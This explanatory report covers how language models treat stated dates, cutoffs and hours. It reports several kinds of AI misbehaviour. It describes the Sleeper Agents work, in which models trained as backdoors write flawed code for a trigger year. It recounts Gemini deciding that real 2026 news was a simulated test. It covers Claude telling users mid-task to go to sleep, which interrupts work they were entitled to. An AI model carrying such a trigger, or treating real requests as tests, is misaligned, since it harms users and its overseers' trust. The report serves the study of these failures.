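With the ban, GPT-4o leaked more than ten times as often when the event was one week after the cutoff as when it was one year after. If the models compared the two dates, the size of the gap shouldn't matter, because both events are equally unknowable. Asai and colleagues found a smaller effect with Llama, whose success rate under the plain instruction rose from 67.3% when the cutoff was in the year of the event to 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on which dates and events tend to appear together in text. If so, a cutoff close to the event would make a model more likely to recall it.

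Gemini seems to have failed for a different reason. It ignored the ban almost completely for events a week away, but leaked only 20% of the time when the self-check made it review its own answer. It could evidently compare a date with a cutoff, but usually didn't unless the prompt made this a separate task.

The date-only figures probably exaggerate the failure. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to ignore later knowledge, and the questions describe the event as something that has already happened. One asks when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground off Italy, "causing 32 deaths". A model could reasonably infer that the question was written after the shipwreck, regardless of the date in the prompt. In the published version of this example, the stated date is January 28, 2012, fifteen days after the accident, so a correct answer would not leak any later knowledge.

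In the share-price task, the model had to predict the price of one of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and a forecast within 3% of the real price counted as a leak. An explicit ban cut leakage from 86.6% to 7.2% for GPT-4o and from 36.2% to 5.9% for Gemini, but only from 86.6% to 43.9% for Claude. With the ban, the average gap between GPT-4o's forecasts and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491, more than the price of most of these shares. The model may have produced poor forecasts to avoid the real prices. But this measure of quality could also penalize a good forecast made without leakage. Alphabet and Amazon each split their shares 20-for-1 in mid-2022, and many of the forecasts seem to start from before then, so a forecast based only on what was known in 2021 could be about 20 times too high.

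The other two tasks ask for several items at once. When the models listed facts about a Wikipedia topic, leakage was between 10% and 23%, and no prompt changed it much. When they listed notable research papers from the first part of a given year, leakage was between 66% and 86%, except that the self-check reduced it to about 40% for Claude and Gemini. GPT-4o's leakage was still 81% with the self-check.

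The figures for papers sound worse than they are. Each fits a whole number of lists out of at most 98, the number of research fields in the test, so they seem to be percentages of lists that contain at least one late paper. If a list has five papers and each is late with probability *p*, the share of lists with a late paper is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which reaches 80% when *p* is about 28%. The task also requires knowing the month each paper appeared. Someone who knows that a paper came out in 2014, but not whether it was in May or October, could make the same mistakes while trying to respect the cutoff.

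### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The opposite conflict became well known in November 2025, after Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it insisted that it was 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, and that it rejected them all. In Karpathy's words, quoted by van Adrichem and colleagues, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

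Gemini 3 accepted the date and apologized once it could search for current information itself. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its message to Karpathy that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

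It was partly reasonable for Gemini 3 to trust the search results more than the user's evidence, because users can invent articles and edit screenshots but normally have no control over what a search tool returns. The search may also have persuaded the model by providing many details that agreed with each other. One conversation isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Gemini 3's mistake was to treat 2025 as a surprising claim that needed extraordinary proof, although a model whose data end in 2024 should expect people to use it in 2025 or later.

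A second Google model made a similar mistake in September 2025. Willison asked Nano Banana, which generates images, for the main world events of December 2024. It replied that this date was in the future, even though Google's documentation gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2025. The model placed the present at least six months before the end of its training text. Its prompt may not have included a date to correct the default it learned in training.

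### The date a model should expect

A model can estimate the present even without a date line, by combining its cutoff with what it knows about how companies release and use models. Suppose a company releases a model 8 months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the next 12 months. Then:

```
first use               = 8 months after the cutoff
last use                = 8 + 12        = 20 months after the cutoff
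expected date of use    = (8 + 20) / 2  = 14 months after the cutoff
standard deviation      = 12 / √12      ≈ 3.5 months
```

If the cutoff is the end of December 2024, the best single guess for the current date is the end of February 2026. The cutoff is one of the worst guesses, because nobody outside the company uses the model until eight months later. A model with only a rough estimate of its cutoff should guess an even later date, because its knowledge seems to end earlier than it does.

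How much should a date line change this guess? Suppose that a date line is correct 99% of the time, and that a wrong one is equally likely to name any of 120 months. Karpathy's test took place in the 11th month after the end of 2024, which is within the 12 months of expected use. Before reading the line, the model should give that month a probability of 1 in 12. The two ways in which the line could name it then compare as follows:

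```
the line is correct   = 0.99 × 1/12     = 0.0825
the line is wrong     = 0.01 × 1/120    ≈ 0.00008
odds                  = 0.0825 / 0.00008  ≈ 990 to 1
```

The model should therefore weight the stated date at about 99.9% and its own guess at about 0.1%. The weighted average would differ from the stated date by only a few hours.

Karpathy stated the date himself, and a user is more likely than software to give a false date as a joke. But even if users were wrong about the date 20% of the time, the same calculation would give odds of 40 to 1 in favor of 2025. If a tester chose only plausible false dates, from the same 12 months, the stated month would not be evidence either way, and the model should give the line the same credence as date lines in general. To reject a line that is 99% reliable, the model would have to put the chance of being in use that month below about 1 in 12,000.

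People use models for longer than a year. Suppose that 10% of use comes in the three years after the 20th month. If a prompt then states a date 30 months after the cutoff, the odds that the date is correct are still about 33 to 1. An unusually late date should therefore make a model slightly less certain, but should not make it refuse.

A stated date before the model's training cutoff cannot be the real date. If a model trained on data from 2024 has a system prompt that gives the date as 2018, either the date is a mistake or someone wants the model to pretend. The sensible response to an instruction like the one in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* is to answer as if the date were real without treating it as real. A model that reasons well should accept dates after its cutoff as true and treat earlier ones as hypothetical, but Gemini 3 treated a date after its cutoff as hypothetical.

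### An unexpected date taken as a sign of a test

This habit continued after the release. In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) described how Gemini 3.0 Pro handled questions about current events when it could use search. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in the reasoning displayed before its answer, it mistook news from 2026 for satire or an alternate reality. Asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, whether the user wanted predictions, and whether "a specific testing mode might be active".

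His clearest example is a question about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*. Gemini's reasoning describes the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and concludes that someone is testing how it handles information about the future. The prompt correctly gives the current time as February 12, 2026, but the reasoning treats this as further support for its false conclusion.

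February 12, 2026 is a little over 13 months after the end of 2024, almost exactly the expected date in the worked example. It could be evidence of a test only if such a date were more common in tests than in ordinary use. Tests before the release took place by November 2025, so a true date line would have given an earlier date. Tests after the release would show the same dates as ordinary conversations. Only a test with a deliberately false future date fits the model's theory, and such tests would have to be very common to outnumber ordinary Gemini conversations in February.

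The model did more than associate the stated date with other text. It compared the date with what it had learned in training and built explanations for the difference. It reasoned from the false premise that the present must be close to the end of its training text, so it treated every new fact from 2026 as another piece of the simulation. These are one user's examples, and displayed reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, but the first question he thought of for the post produced the problem.

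jefftk found that the answers were nearly always reasonable, and that the main cost was the time and tokens spent on elaborate hypotheticals. That could change when a model takes actions. If it believes that a real request is part of a simulation, it may also believe that deleting a file or sending an email has no real consequences. The examples also show that search doesn't reliably solve the problem. It ended the argument with Karpathy, but three months later Gemini was treating search results as fabricated.

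Developers can use the system prompt to explain the gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude Opus 5 to answer like someone from May 2026 talking to a person from the current date. This instruction presents the gap as normal and implies that some news will be unfamiliar to the model. A template that only lists the two dates, like the one for gpt-oss, requires the model to infer what the gap means.

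Training can also help. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a year in the system prompt, and it became much better at naming a stated year. But Gemini could read the date in its prompt correctly and still concluded that the date was part of a test.

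## Models fine-tuned to act on a stated year

An irrelevant date line can change a model's borderline answers, but it rarely changes how the model approaches a task. Zahran and colleagues tested January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000, which a misconfigured computer clock might supply. Both dates fall long before the models' knowledge cutoffs, yet they changed accuracy by no more than about 6 percentage points, much like randomly chosen recent dates. The researchers had to search deliberately to find dates that lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by up to 36.5 points, and all of those dates were outside 2024 to 2026.

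Nobody had trained those models to respond to particular dates. Fine-tuning can strengthen the response so much that shifting the stated year by one changes what the model does.

### Safe code in one year and flawed code in the next

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code for prompts stating one year and flawed code for prompts stating the next. Researchers call this a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to care which year a model treats as current, since an adversary who manipulates that year could set off the hidden behavior.

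Fine-tuning makes each example reply more probable after its prompt. If only the year in the prompt indicates which kind of reply follows, the model has to use the year to predict the replies well. The year is rarely this useful for predicting ordinary training text.

A trained switch is different from a token effect, because the model responds to one particular change of characters and a placebo string should not set it off. The switch therefore proves that the model reads the date and uses it. It doesn't prove that the model treats the date as a date. At least three rules would fit training examples from two years equally well, and they differ only for other years:

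| Rule the model might have learned | Code for an earlier year | Code for a later year |
|---|---|---|
| Write flawed code if the exact digits of the second year appear | Safe | Safe |
| Write flawed code unless the exact digits of the first year appear | Flawed | Flawed |
| Write flawed code from the second year onward | Safe | Flawed |

Only the last rule depends on the order of the years. A model that had memorized a string would follow one of the other two, and its behavior would differ just as much between the two training years. Even a large difference between those years therefore doesn't show which rule the model learned. Testing it on other years, or on the same year written in other ways, can.

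A small change in a model's score can also change its output. *Keeping in Time* (2023) describes a model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, with a year written in front of each text. It labeled "I really do enjoy being single" positive with 2013 or 2018 in front and negative with 2023. The scores were 0.503, 0.510 and 0.495, and anything above 0.5 counted as positive. Since a difference of at most 0.015 changed the label, how often a behavior occurs with each stated year is better evidence of a strong response than a single changed answer.

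### Years missing from the training examples

Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model to act on a stated year, using system prompts that stated only 2023. When new prompts stated other years, the model nearly always gave the stated year, so it had not merely memorized 2023. Its average error was 0.45 years, compared with 6.82 years after ordinary fine-tuning.

The result rules out a memorized string, but the model could have succeeded by copying four digits from the prompt into its answer, which works for any year and requires no idea of what a year is. The larger OLMo 2 model, with 7 billion weights, gave the stated year every time after ordinary fine-tuning, so it didn't need the special examples.

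Verb tense is a better check, since the model can't get it right by copying. Fine-tuning taught the small model to report the stated year, but its tense almost never followed that year, and the fine-tuning may have made the mismatch worse. For all eight target years that the researchers report in detail, the tense changed at the same year with and without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the correct tense less probability. With 1988 in the prompt, it rose from 0.64 to 0.96.

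Dhingra and colleagues trained their model with year prefixes from 2010 to 2018, then tested it with later years. For one test, they wrote 86 questions about places, some whose answers change often and some whose answers never change. A model that uses the prefix correctly should become less confident about where the NBA All-Star Game will be held as the year gets later, but stay confident about the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle.

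The model's uncertainty rose most for the facts that change often. For the other facts it stayed nearly flat until 2022, which is evidence against a memorized link between particular prefixes and answers. After 2022 the model became less certain about the permanent facts too. Permanent facts, such as a landmark's location, are no more likely to change in those years, so the model may have been responding to an unfamiliar number. A second model, trained on the same news without prefixes, also ranked the kinds of facts correctly, so the model didn't need dated training to learn which facts change.

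### Behavior that the fine-tuning data never contained

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025), a stated year triggered behavior that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. The model had combined that data with what it had learned about the year in earlier training.

This is much stronger evidence against memorization than a switch between two trained years, because memorizing a trigger requires examples that pair it with the behavior, and here there were none. The connection between the year and the behavior had to come from earlier training on text about things associated with that year. Such a learned association doesn't require the model to work out what the year implies for the user's task, or even to treat it as the current year in any other respect.

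In a harmless parallel, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions with the answers that were correct in 2010, without stating the year in the prompts. The model's score against the 2010 answers to other questions rose to as much as 2.8 times the original model's. These test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model could not have memorized their answers during fine-tuning. It seems to have learned to prefer knowledge from around 2010, much of which it already had.

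In that experiment the facts pointed to a period, whereas in Betley and colleagues' experiment a stated year brought out behavior associated with it. Both results depend on links that a model learned before fine-tuning. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) examines such links with a transcoder, a tool that breaks part of a model's calculation into features, each of which responds to a recognizable kind of text. Some features responded only to the form of a year, such as any year starting with 20. Others responded to the names of public figures from a particular time or to language about the coronavirus pandemic. The features for names appeared as early as the fourth layer, alongside the numerical ones, so the model doesn't seem to process the number first and add its associations only much later. But finding a feature that responds to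 pandemic language doesn't by itself show that the model uses that feature when a prompt says 2020.

The attention heads that Park and colleagues studied are more direct evidence that models can respond to more than the digits of a year, because these heads also respond to wordings such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". They played no comparable role in questions about Roman numerals or the number of sides of a triangle, so numbers alone didn't activate them.

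The response to the indirect wording was weaker, though. Park and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how well the parts of the model they had identified could reproduce its behavior on their own. For questions about presidents, the score was about 40 with the indirect wording, but 61 for Argentina and 66 for South Korea with the year in digits. A backdoor that relied on these heads might therefore respond to a description of the year, but less reliably than to the year in digits.

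### Training a model to compare dates

Training can also reward a model for comparing a stated date with the facts in an answer. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" reduced leakage more than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". An instruction also worked better before the question than after it.

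They conclude that models respond to the wording of a cutoff without checking each fact against the date. The difference between the two wordings only weakly supports this, because the second never forbids the model to use later knowledge. The effect of position is better evidence, because moving the same sentence to the end of the prompt leaves the cutoff unchanged. A model that checked every fact against the date should do about equally well in either position.

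To reduce leakage, the researchers trained models to judge answers. They gave a stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer, and it explained which claims came from after the cutoff before giving a verdict. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on these explanations and verdicts. They report that average leakage fell by 41.89 percentage points for the model with 7 billion weights and 37.79 points for the one with 14 billion.

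Ding and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on correct answers could not achieve this, because an answer is valid only in relation to a cutoff. With *x* as the question, *y* as the answer and *t* as the cutoff,

Valid(*y* | *x*, *t*) ≠ Valid(*y* | *x*).

If the training prompts state a cutoff date and the right answer changes with it, training a model to imitate the answers rewards it for using the date. For example, a description of Twitter that mentions its purchase by Elon Musk is fine with a cutoff in 2023 but not with one in 2015. Dhingra and colleagues' year prefixes worked this way.

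The new training data may not have required models to compare dates much either. Ding and colleagues turned each question about an event into 12 versions by combining three cutoffs with two wordings and two positions. The varied wording makes it harder for a model to rely on one string. But the cutoffs were 1, 14 and 30 days before the event, so an answer that revealed the outcome was wrong with all three. A model could learn to reject such answers without comparing dates. Adding cutoffs after the event, which would make the same answers acceptable, would have tested whether the model had learned how the cutoff relates to the event date.

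Their second task, writing about Wikipedia topics as of an earlier date, is harder because a response can mix facts from before and after the cutoff. The models also had to write their own answers in the test, although they had been trained only to judge answers written for them. A memorized response to a date string would not explain that transfer well.

### Recognizing events after the cutoff

A prompt can reveal the time without stating it. Price and colleagues (2024) studied whether models can distinguish news headlines published before their training cutoff from later ones. A model has to judge by a headline's content, so it can't rely on a memorized date string. It also can't have memorized the later headlines, since they weren't in its training text.

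However, a model could separate the two groups by how unfamiliar the headlines are, without estimating when the events happened. Researchers measure this unfamiliarity as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text. The effect is easier to see in models trained only on old text, because many known events happened after their cutoffs.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal began to rise around each model's cutoff and was higher for later events. The prompts included the year of each event, so unfamiliar year numbers may have caused some of the increase.

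*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 and a test that controls for text difficulty. The test divides the model's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same passages, then compares the result for events after 1840 with the result for events up to 1820. The ratio was about 1.38, compared with 0.99 to 1.01 for four general-purpose models without that cutoff.

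Other models trained on old Chinese text also showed an increase, including one whose training collection contained the very work used in the test. Dividing by their ratios gives a rough idea of how much the cutoff itself might contribute:

```
ratio for the model with the 1840 cutoff   ≈ 1.38
ratios for other models of older text      = 1.09 to 1.20
remaining increase                         = 1.38 / 1.20 to 1.38 / 1.09

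≈ 1.15 to 1.27
```

About a quarter to a half of the increase may therefore have come from something other than the cutoff, such as changes in the language of the histories. The increase was also gradual and began before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of the training text end in 1820. Surprisal can separate the distant past from events well after a cutoff, but it is much less useful near the cutoff. A model that used it to recognize "future" headlines would make many mistakes about the last months of its training period.

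Refusals are an even less reliable sign, because they can reflect a model's general caution as much as the date of an event. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events and found that accuracy fell and most models refused more often for events from 2023 to 2025, in line with their cutoffs. But one model, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often for events from before its cutoff.

Models are also poor at reporting their own knowledge cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' published cutoffs with the dates models give when asked and with estimates from its own test. Eight models from AI21, Anthropic, Cohere and Google gave earlier dates than their developers did. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022, while Anthropic gave April 2024. The benchmark detected two changes in that model's knowledge, in September 2023 and March 2024, both later than the date the model gave.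 A model can therefore respond differently to events before and after its real cutoff and still give the wrong date for that cutoff.

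## Sleep advice and the hour of the day

In spring 2026, many users reported that Claude told them to go to sleep in the middle of a task. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of these complaints on Reddit, going back months. According to *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, a post on a site for programmers, the complaints were about Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

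Claude often gave this advice at the wrong time of day. One user wrote that it "often does it at like 8:30 in the morning" and suggests continuing in the morning. *Claude fordert Nutzer auf, schlafen zu gehen* (2026) describes Claude wishing users good night, sometimes in the middle of the day.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied on X on May 11 that the habit was a "bit of a character tic" and that he hoped to fix it in future models. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) adds that, in his experience, Claude often had the time wrong. According to IBM (2026), Claude had sometimes told him to sleep during the day, but he found the advice "very useful when right".

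If Claude gave sleep advice without regard to the hour, it would still be right some of the time. For example, if three in ten long conversations took place late at night, the advice would suit the hour three times in ten. Users would find it thoughtful at midnight and absurd in the morning, which is roughly how they describe Claude's actual advice. The complaints don't measure how often Claude was wrong, because people are more likely to post about a good-night message at 8:30 in the morning than about one at midnight.

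### What Claude could know about the hour

IBM infers from McAllister's daytime experience that the habit isn't tied to a timestamp. That is probably right, but a model could also give sleep advice at the wrong time because its prompt stated the wrong hour.

It is unclear whether the prompt stated an hour. Anthropic gives only the current date as an example of what its app prompts supply. The placeholder in the newer prompts is called "currentDateTime", which suggests that it might include the hour. Even if it does, Claude would receive the hour at which the conversation started, which would be badly out of date after a long session.

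A time-zone error could explain a few of the cases. Servers often use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). When it is 8:30 a.m. in Sydney in May, it is 10:30 p.m. the previous day in UTC, so "good night" would be reasonable. But the error would not explain a "good night" at 8:30 a.m. in New York or Los Angeles, when it is 12:30 p.m. and 3:30 p.m. UTC, respectively.

Some of these users may also have returned to a conversation from the night before. Unless the messages carry timestamps, the prompt doesn't show the gap, and the model receives last night's "I should go to bed soon" directly before this morning's question. Claude's own words stay in the prompt too. Once it has written "tonight", it is more likely to write about the night again, which may be why it told one user to go to bed "for the THIRD time tonight".

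### Explanations for the habit

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude was reflecting text about the human need for sleep from thousands of books in its training data. This explains where the words come from but not why the complaints were about Claude, since other companies train their models on much of the same text.

McAllister's phrase "character tic" points to a later stage of training, when developers shape a model's personality. In early 2026, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated replies, a habit it had picked up at that stage. Exame reports that OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy". The reward signal, which is the score a model is trained to increase, had favored metaphors about fantasy creatures 76.2% of the time, and the habit spread to replies for users who had never chosen that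 personality.

Sleep advice could have spread in the same way. If the reward signal slightly favored replies that ended with a kind remark, and that remark was often "get some rest", the model would learn to write the phrase more often, but wouldn't necessarily learn to check whether it was night. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation.

Some users blamed the sleep advice on Anthropic's guidance about wellbeing. IBM quotes the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, including that it should pay attention to users' wellbeing and avoid encouraging excessive use. The November 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 5 also calls for consistent care for a person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", though Anthropic wrote it for a later model than the ones in the complaints. The prompt contains no instruction to recommend sleep, but a model could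 easily interpret a general instruction to care about health as a reason to do so.

Quiroz-Gutierrez considers a deliberate wellbeing feature unlikely because Claude receives no information about how much someone has used it. However, Claude receives the current conversation, so it can respond to that conversation's length without usage statistics.

The wellbeing instructions in the app's system prompt are unlikely to be the whole cause. *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained* recommends adding an instruction not to comment on the user's sleep, energy or wellbeing, and claims that this works in the app, in the programming tool Claude Code and through the API. The app's prompt doesn't apply through the API, so if users had the problem there, at least part of it must come from training. Even if the added instruction works, that doesn't reveal the cause, because the instruction would suppress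 sleep advice from any source.

The length of the conversation is another possible cue. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Explains Claude's 'Go To Bed' Messages As Quirky AI Trait* (2026), the advice comes after long chats. Leo Derikiants, co-founder of an AI research lab, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude writes closing phrases when its context window, which limits how much text it can use at once, is nearly full.

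A nearly full window should be rare in the app, though. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), software has summarized earlier messages since November 2025 when a chat approaches the limit, so most conversations can continue indefinitely. Length could still matter well before the limit. In stories, emails and chat logs, people usually say good night near the end of an exchange, so a model could learn to associate a long exchange with a farewell.

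Anthropic may also signal directly to the model that a conversation is long. The Opus 5 prompt mentions a "long_conversation_reminder", text that Anthropic can add to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. If the spring models received a similar reminder, it would have indicated the conversation's length but not the hour.

The topic of a conversation may also contribute to sleep advice. Written accounts of long debugging sessions often take place late at night, so a frustrating programming session resembles them even at noon.

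Another theory is that Anthropic wanted to save computation by ending long chats. Quiroz-Gutierrez doubts this because the company had just made a deal for more computing capacity, but the habit had started months before the deal. A better objection is that Anthropic already has usage limits, which save computation far more reliably than a suggestion the user can ignore.

In the most plausible account, which combines several of these, training gave Claude a habit of kind farewells that long or tiring conversations bring out. This would still be a learned association, but the cue would be the conversation's length or topic instead of a stated time. A mention of bedtime is therefore poor evidence that a model has responded to the hour.

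### Changes since May 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation for the habit, a measurement of how often it occurred, or confirmation of a fix. It released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 and four more models for general use by September 1, and the release notes for these models don't mention sleep advice.

The published prompts don't settle the matter either. Anthropic does use them to correct verbal habits, and the prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 tell Claude to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly", an instruction Willison links to a common complaint about its style. The Opus 5 prompt has no similar instruction about sleep. Anthropic may have fixed the habit of giving sleep advice in training, left it alone, or addressed it in unpublished parts of the prompt.

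In July, Anthropic added a feature that does use a clock. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced optional quiet hours and break reminders but did not mention the sleep advice. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose the days and times for quiet hours and see a reminder if they open Claude during them. They can also ask for a reminder after a set amount of daily use, and they can dismiss both kinds of reminder.

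A scheduled reminder avoids both problems users had with the sleep advice. It doesn't depend on the model guessing the time, and the user decides which hours are for rest, so someone who works nights can choose nine in the morning to five in the afternoon.

### Does a stated hour change the reply?

The sleep advice doesn't show how a model responds when the prompt does state an hour. Kelvin Law's test seems to be the only one that has measured this with a recent model. GPT-5.1's scores on 20 puzzles differed by no more than 4 points between any two stated hours.

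```
answers at each hour                      = 20 puzzles × 20 repeats   = 400
gap between the best and worst hours      = up to 4% of 400           = 16 answers
answers to a single puzzle at each hour                               = 20
```

The gap between the best and worst hours is smaller than what a single puzzle adds to the score. Law's result therefore rules out a large drop in score in the early morning hours on these puzzles, but 20 puzzles are far too few to detect a drop of one or two points.

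Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how "It is 3 AM" in a prompt affects the length, advice, code quality or judgment of replies from a 2025 or 2026 model. Anecdotes from users who try a prompt with and without that sentence are a poor substitute, because adding any sentence will probably change the reply.

### Daily patterns in what people write

A model might respond to the hour because people write differently at different times of day. In 2011, Scott Golder and Michael Macy counted words that express positive and negative feelings in about 509 million public Twitter messages from 2.4 million people in 84 countries. Messages were most positive early in the morning, became less positive during the working day, and recovered in the evening. On weekends the morning peak came about two hours later, presumably because people slept in.

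Programmers' mistakes also vary with the hour. In 2011, Jon Eyolfson, Lin Tan and Patrick Lam studied two large software projects, the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL. They looked for commits, or recorded changes to the code, that introduced a bug someone later had to fix. Commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. were significantly more likely to introduce a bug, and those made between 7 a.m. and noon were less likely to. Tiredness may explain this, but so may differences in who works at night or in the kinds of changes people make then.

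The requests people send to Claude also vary with the time of day. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared how common different kinds of request were at each hour, using conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, a tool for office work.

| Kind of request | Most common time (local) |
|---|---|
| News | 7 a.m. |
| Business correspondence | 10 to 11 a.m., a slight peak |
| Recipes | 6 p.m., at 2.3 times the average |
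| Media recommendations | Evening |
| Sleep advice | Around 5 a.m. |

These peaks show when a type of request makes up a larger share of conversations, which doesn't have to mean more requests. If people ask for sleep advice in 20 of 10,000 conversations at 10 p.m. and in 10 of 1,000 at 5 a.m., the share is five times as high at 5 a.m., but the number of requests is half as large. At 5 a.m., people who can't sleep make up a larger share of those still awake.

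Even a strong pattern is weak evidence of what one user wants. If 2% of all conversations were recipe requests, 2.3 times that share at 6 p.m. would be 4.6%, and more than 95% of conversations at that hour would still be about something else. The hour could help a model interpret an ambiguous request, but the words of the request are usually much better evidence.

### From human patterns to model output

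A model does not necessarily reproduce these patterns when a prompt states an hour. The winter-break hypothesis about GPT-4 Turbo also relied on the unproven assumption that a model will reproduce patterns associated with the date in its prompt.

To learn the link, a model needs training text in which the hour appears next to the writing it affected, but the hour is often missing. Twitter stores the time of a message separately from its words, and a copy made for training may leave the time out. A project's history includes the time of each commit, but the resulting code file normally doesn't. Dhingra and colleagues found that news sentences seldom mention even the year of publication. The hour is probably rarer still.

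When text does mention the hour, it is often the asker's hour, not the answerer's. A programmer may write on a forum that it is 3 a.m. and nothing works, but the answer could come from someone in a time zone where it is morning. Training on such exchanges could teach a model to associate 3 a.m. with questions from tired people, but probably not with bad answers.

Later training should weaken the link further. Developers reward correct answers and working code whatever time the prompt mentions, so a model that wrote worse code when the prompt said it was 3 a.m. would receive less reward. Training doesn't penalize a friendly remark about the late hour in the same way, and may encourage one if it rewards warmth.

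A stated hour should therefore affect what a model writes about the user more than how well it does the task. People often write about being tired at 3 a.m., whereas the link between that hour and faulty code appears mainly in statistical analyses. Law's flat scores fit this prediction, but they come from puzzles, and no published test covers the prediction about what the model writes about the user.

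### When the hour should change a reply

A model should respond to the hour when the hour changes what is true or what the user can sensibly do. Other facts in the prompt affect whether it does, as the examples below show.

| Prompt | Good reply | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 11 p.m. and I need something for a fever. Where can I buy it?" | Suggests a pharmacy that is open at night | Recommends one that closed at six |
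| "It's 2 a.m. and I've been up since six. Should I delete the old database now?" | Recommends waiting until morning if nothing is urgent | Gives the commands without mentioning the risk |
| "It's 3 a.m. and my shift just started. Fix this bug." | Fixes the bug | Tells the user to get some sleep |
| "It's 3 a.m. What is 17 × 24?" | 408 | Gives a different number, or a talk about rest |
| "It's 5 a.m. and I still can't sleep." | Offers help with sleeping | Tells the user to go to sleep |

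The pharmacy example requires temporal inference because the model has to combine the hour with opening times. The model also needs the user's local time, and if it relies on the hour given at the start of a long conversation, it could send someone to a closed pharmacy. In the database example, the hour matters because the user is tired and can't undo the deletion. Tiredness would be irrelevant if the same user asked for a synonym for "quick".

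Night-shift workers are common among users. Anthropic found that work requests made at night and on weekends shift toward the tasks of higher-paid occupations, such as marketing managers and programmers. The company can't identify users' jobs. But the pattern suggests that many people who send work to Claude at night are doing their normal jobs outside normal hours, and advice to stop would at best interrupt them.

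It also matters who stated the hour. A user who writes "it's 3 a.m." usually has a reason for mentioning it, so a few sympathetic words are a natural response. An hour in the system prompt is there whether or not it is relevant to the request, so the user may find a remark about it puzzling or intrusive.

A model can't tell from the prompt "It's 3 a.m. Fix this bug." whether the user is exhausted or has just arrived at work. The safest reply fixes the bug completely and then, at most, adds a brief remark about the hour. If the user isn't tired, reading the remark wastes a few seconds, whereas shortening the fix or postponing it until morning would deny them the help they asked for.

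Repeating advice to sleep can be a mistake even when the advice suits the hour. A user who keeps working after the first suggestion has already declined it, and under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should treat users as capable adults unless it suspects they are minors. A second reminder is reasonable if something has changed, for example if the user starts making errors in commands that could destroy data.

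## Elapsed time, message timestamps and deadlines

A time stated in a prompt identifies one moment. To work out how much time has passed, a model needs a second time or another clue, such as how much text came in between. Elapsed time matters when information can go out of date or a task has a deadline.

### Text length as a clue to time

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed the token-time hypothesis, which holds that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the length of a text how much time has passed. For a model's own output, the relation is

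elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

At a constant speed, a reply twice as long takes twice as long to generate. The time a user takes to send a message isn't proportional to its length, because the user may think about one line for ten minutes or paste a long document in a second. When a model uses tools, the total time isn't proportional to the number of tokens either, because it includes waiting for the tools (*Timely Machine*, 2026).

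To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. They used six versions of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. R1-Distill and QwQ are reasoning models.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | R1-Distill-Llama 70B | QwQ 32B |
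|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replies only | 79.7 | 66.8 | 91.3 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 91.5 |
| A hint that time is proportional to tokens | 83.0 | 71.2 | 93.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| Token counts | 99.4 | 92.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 76.8 | 80.9 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
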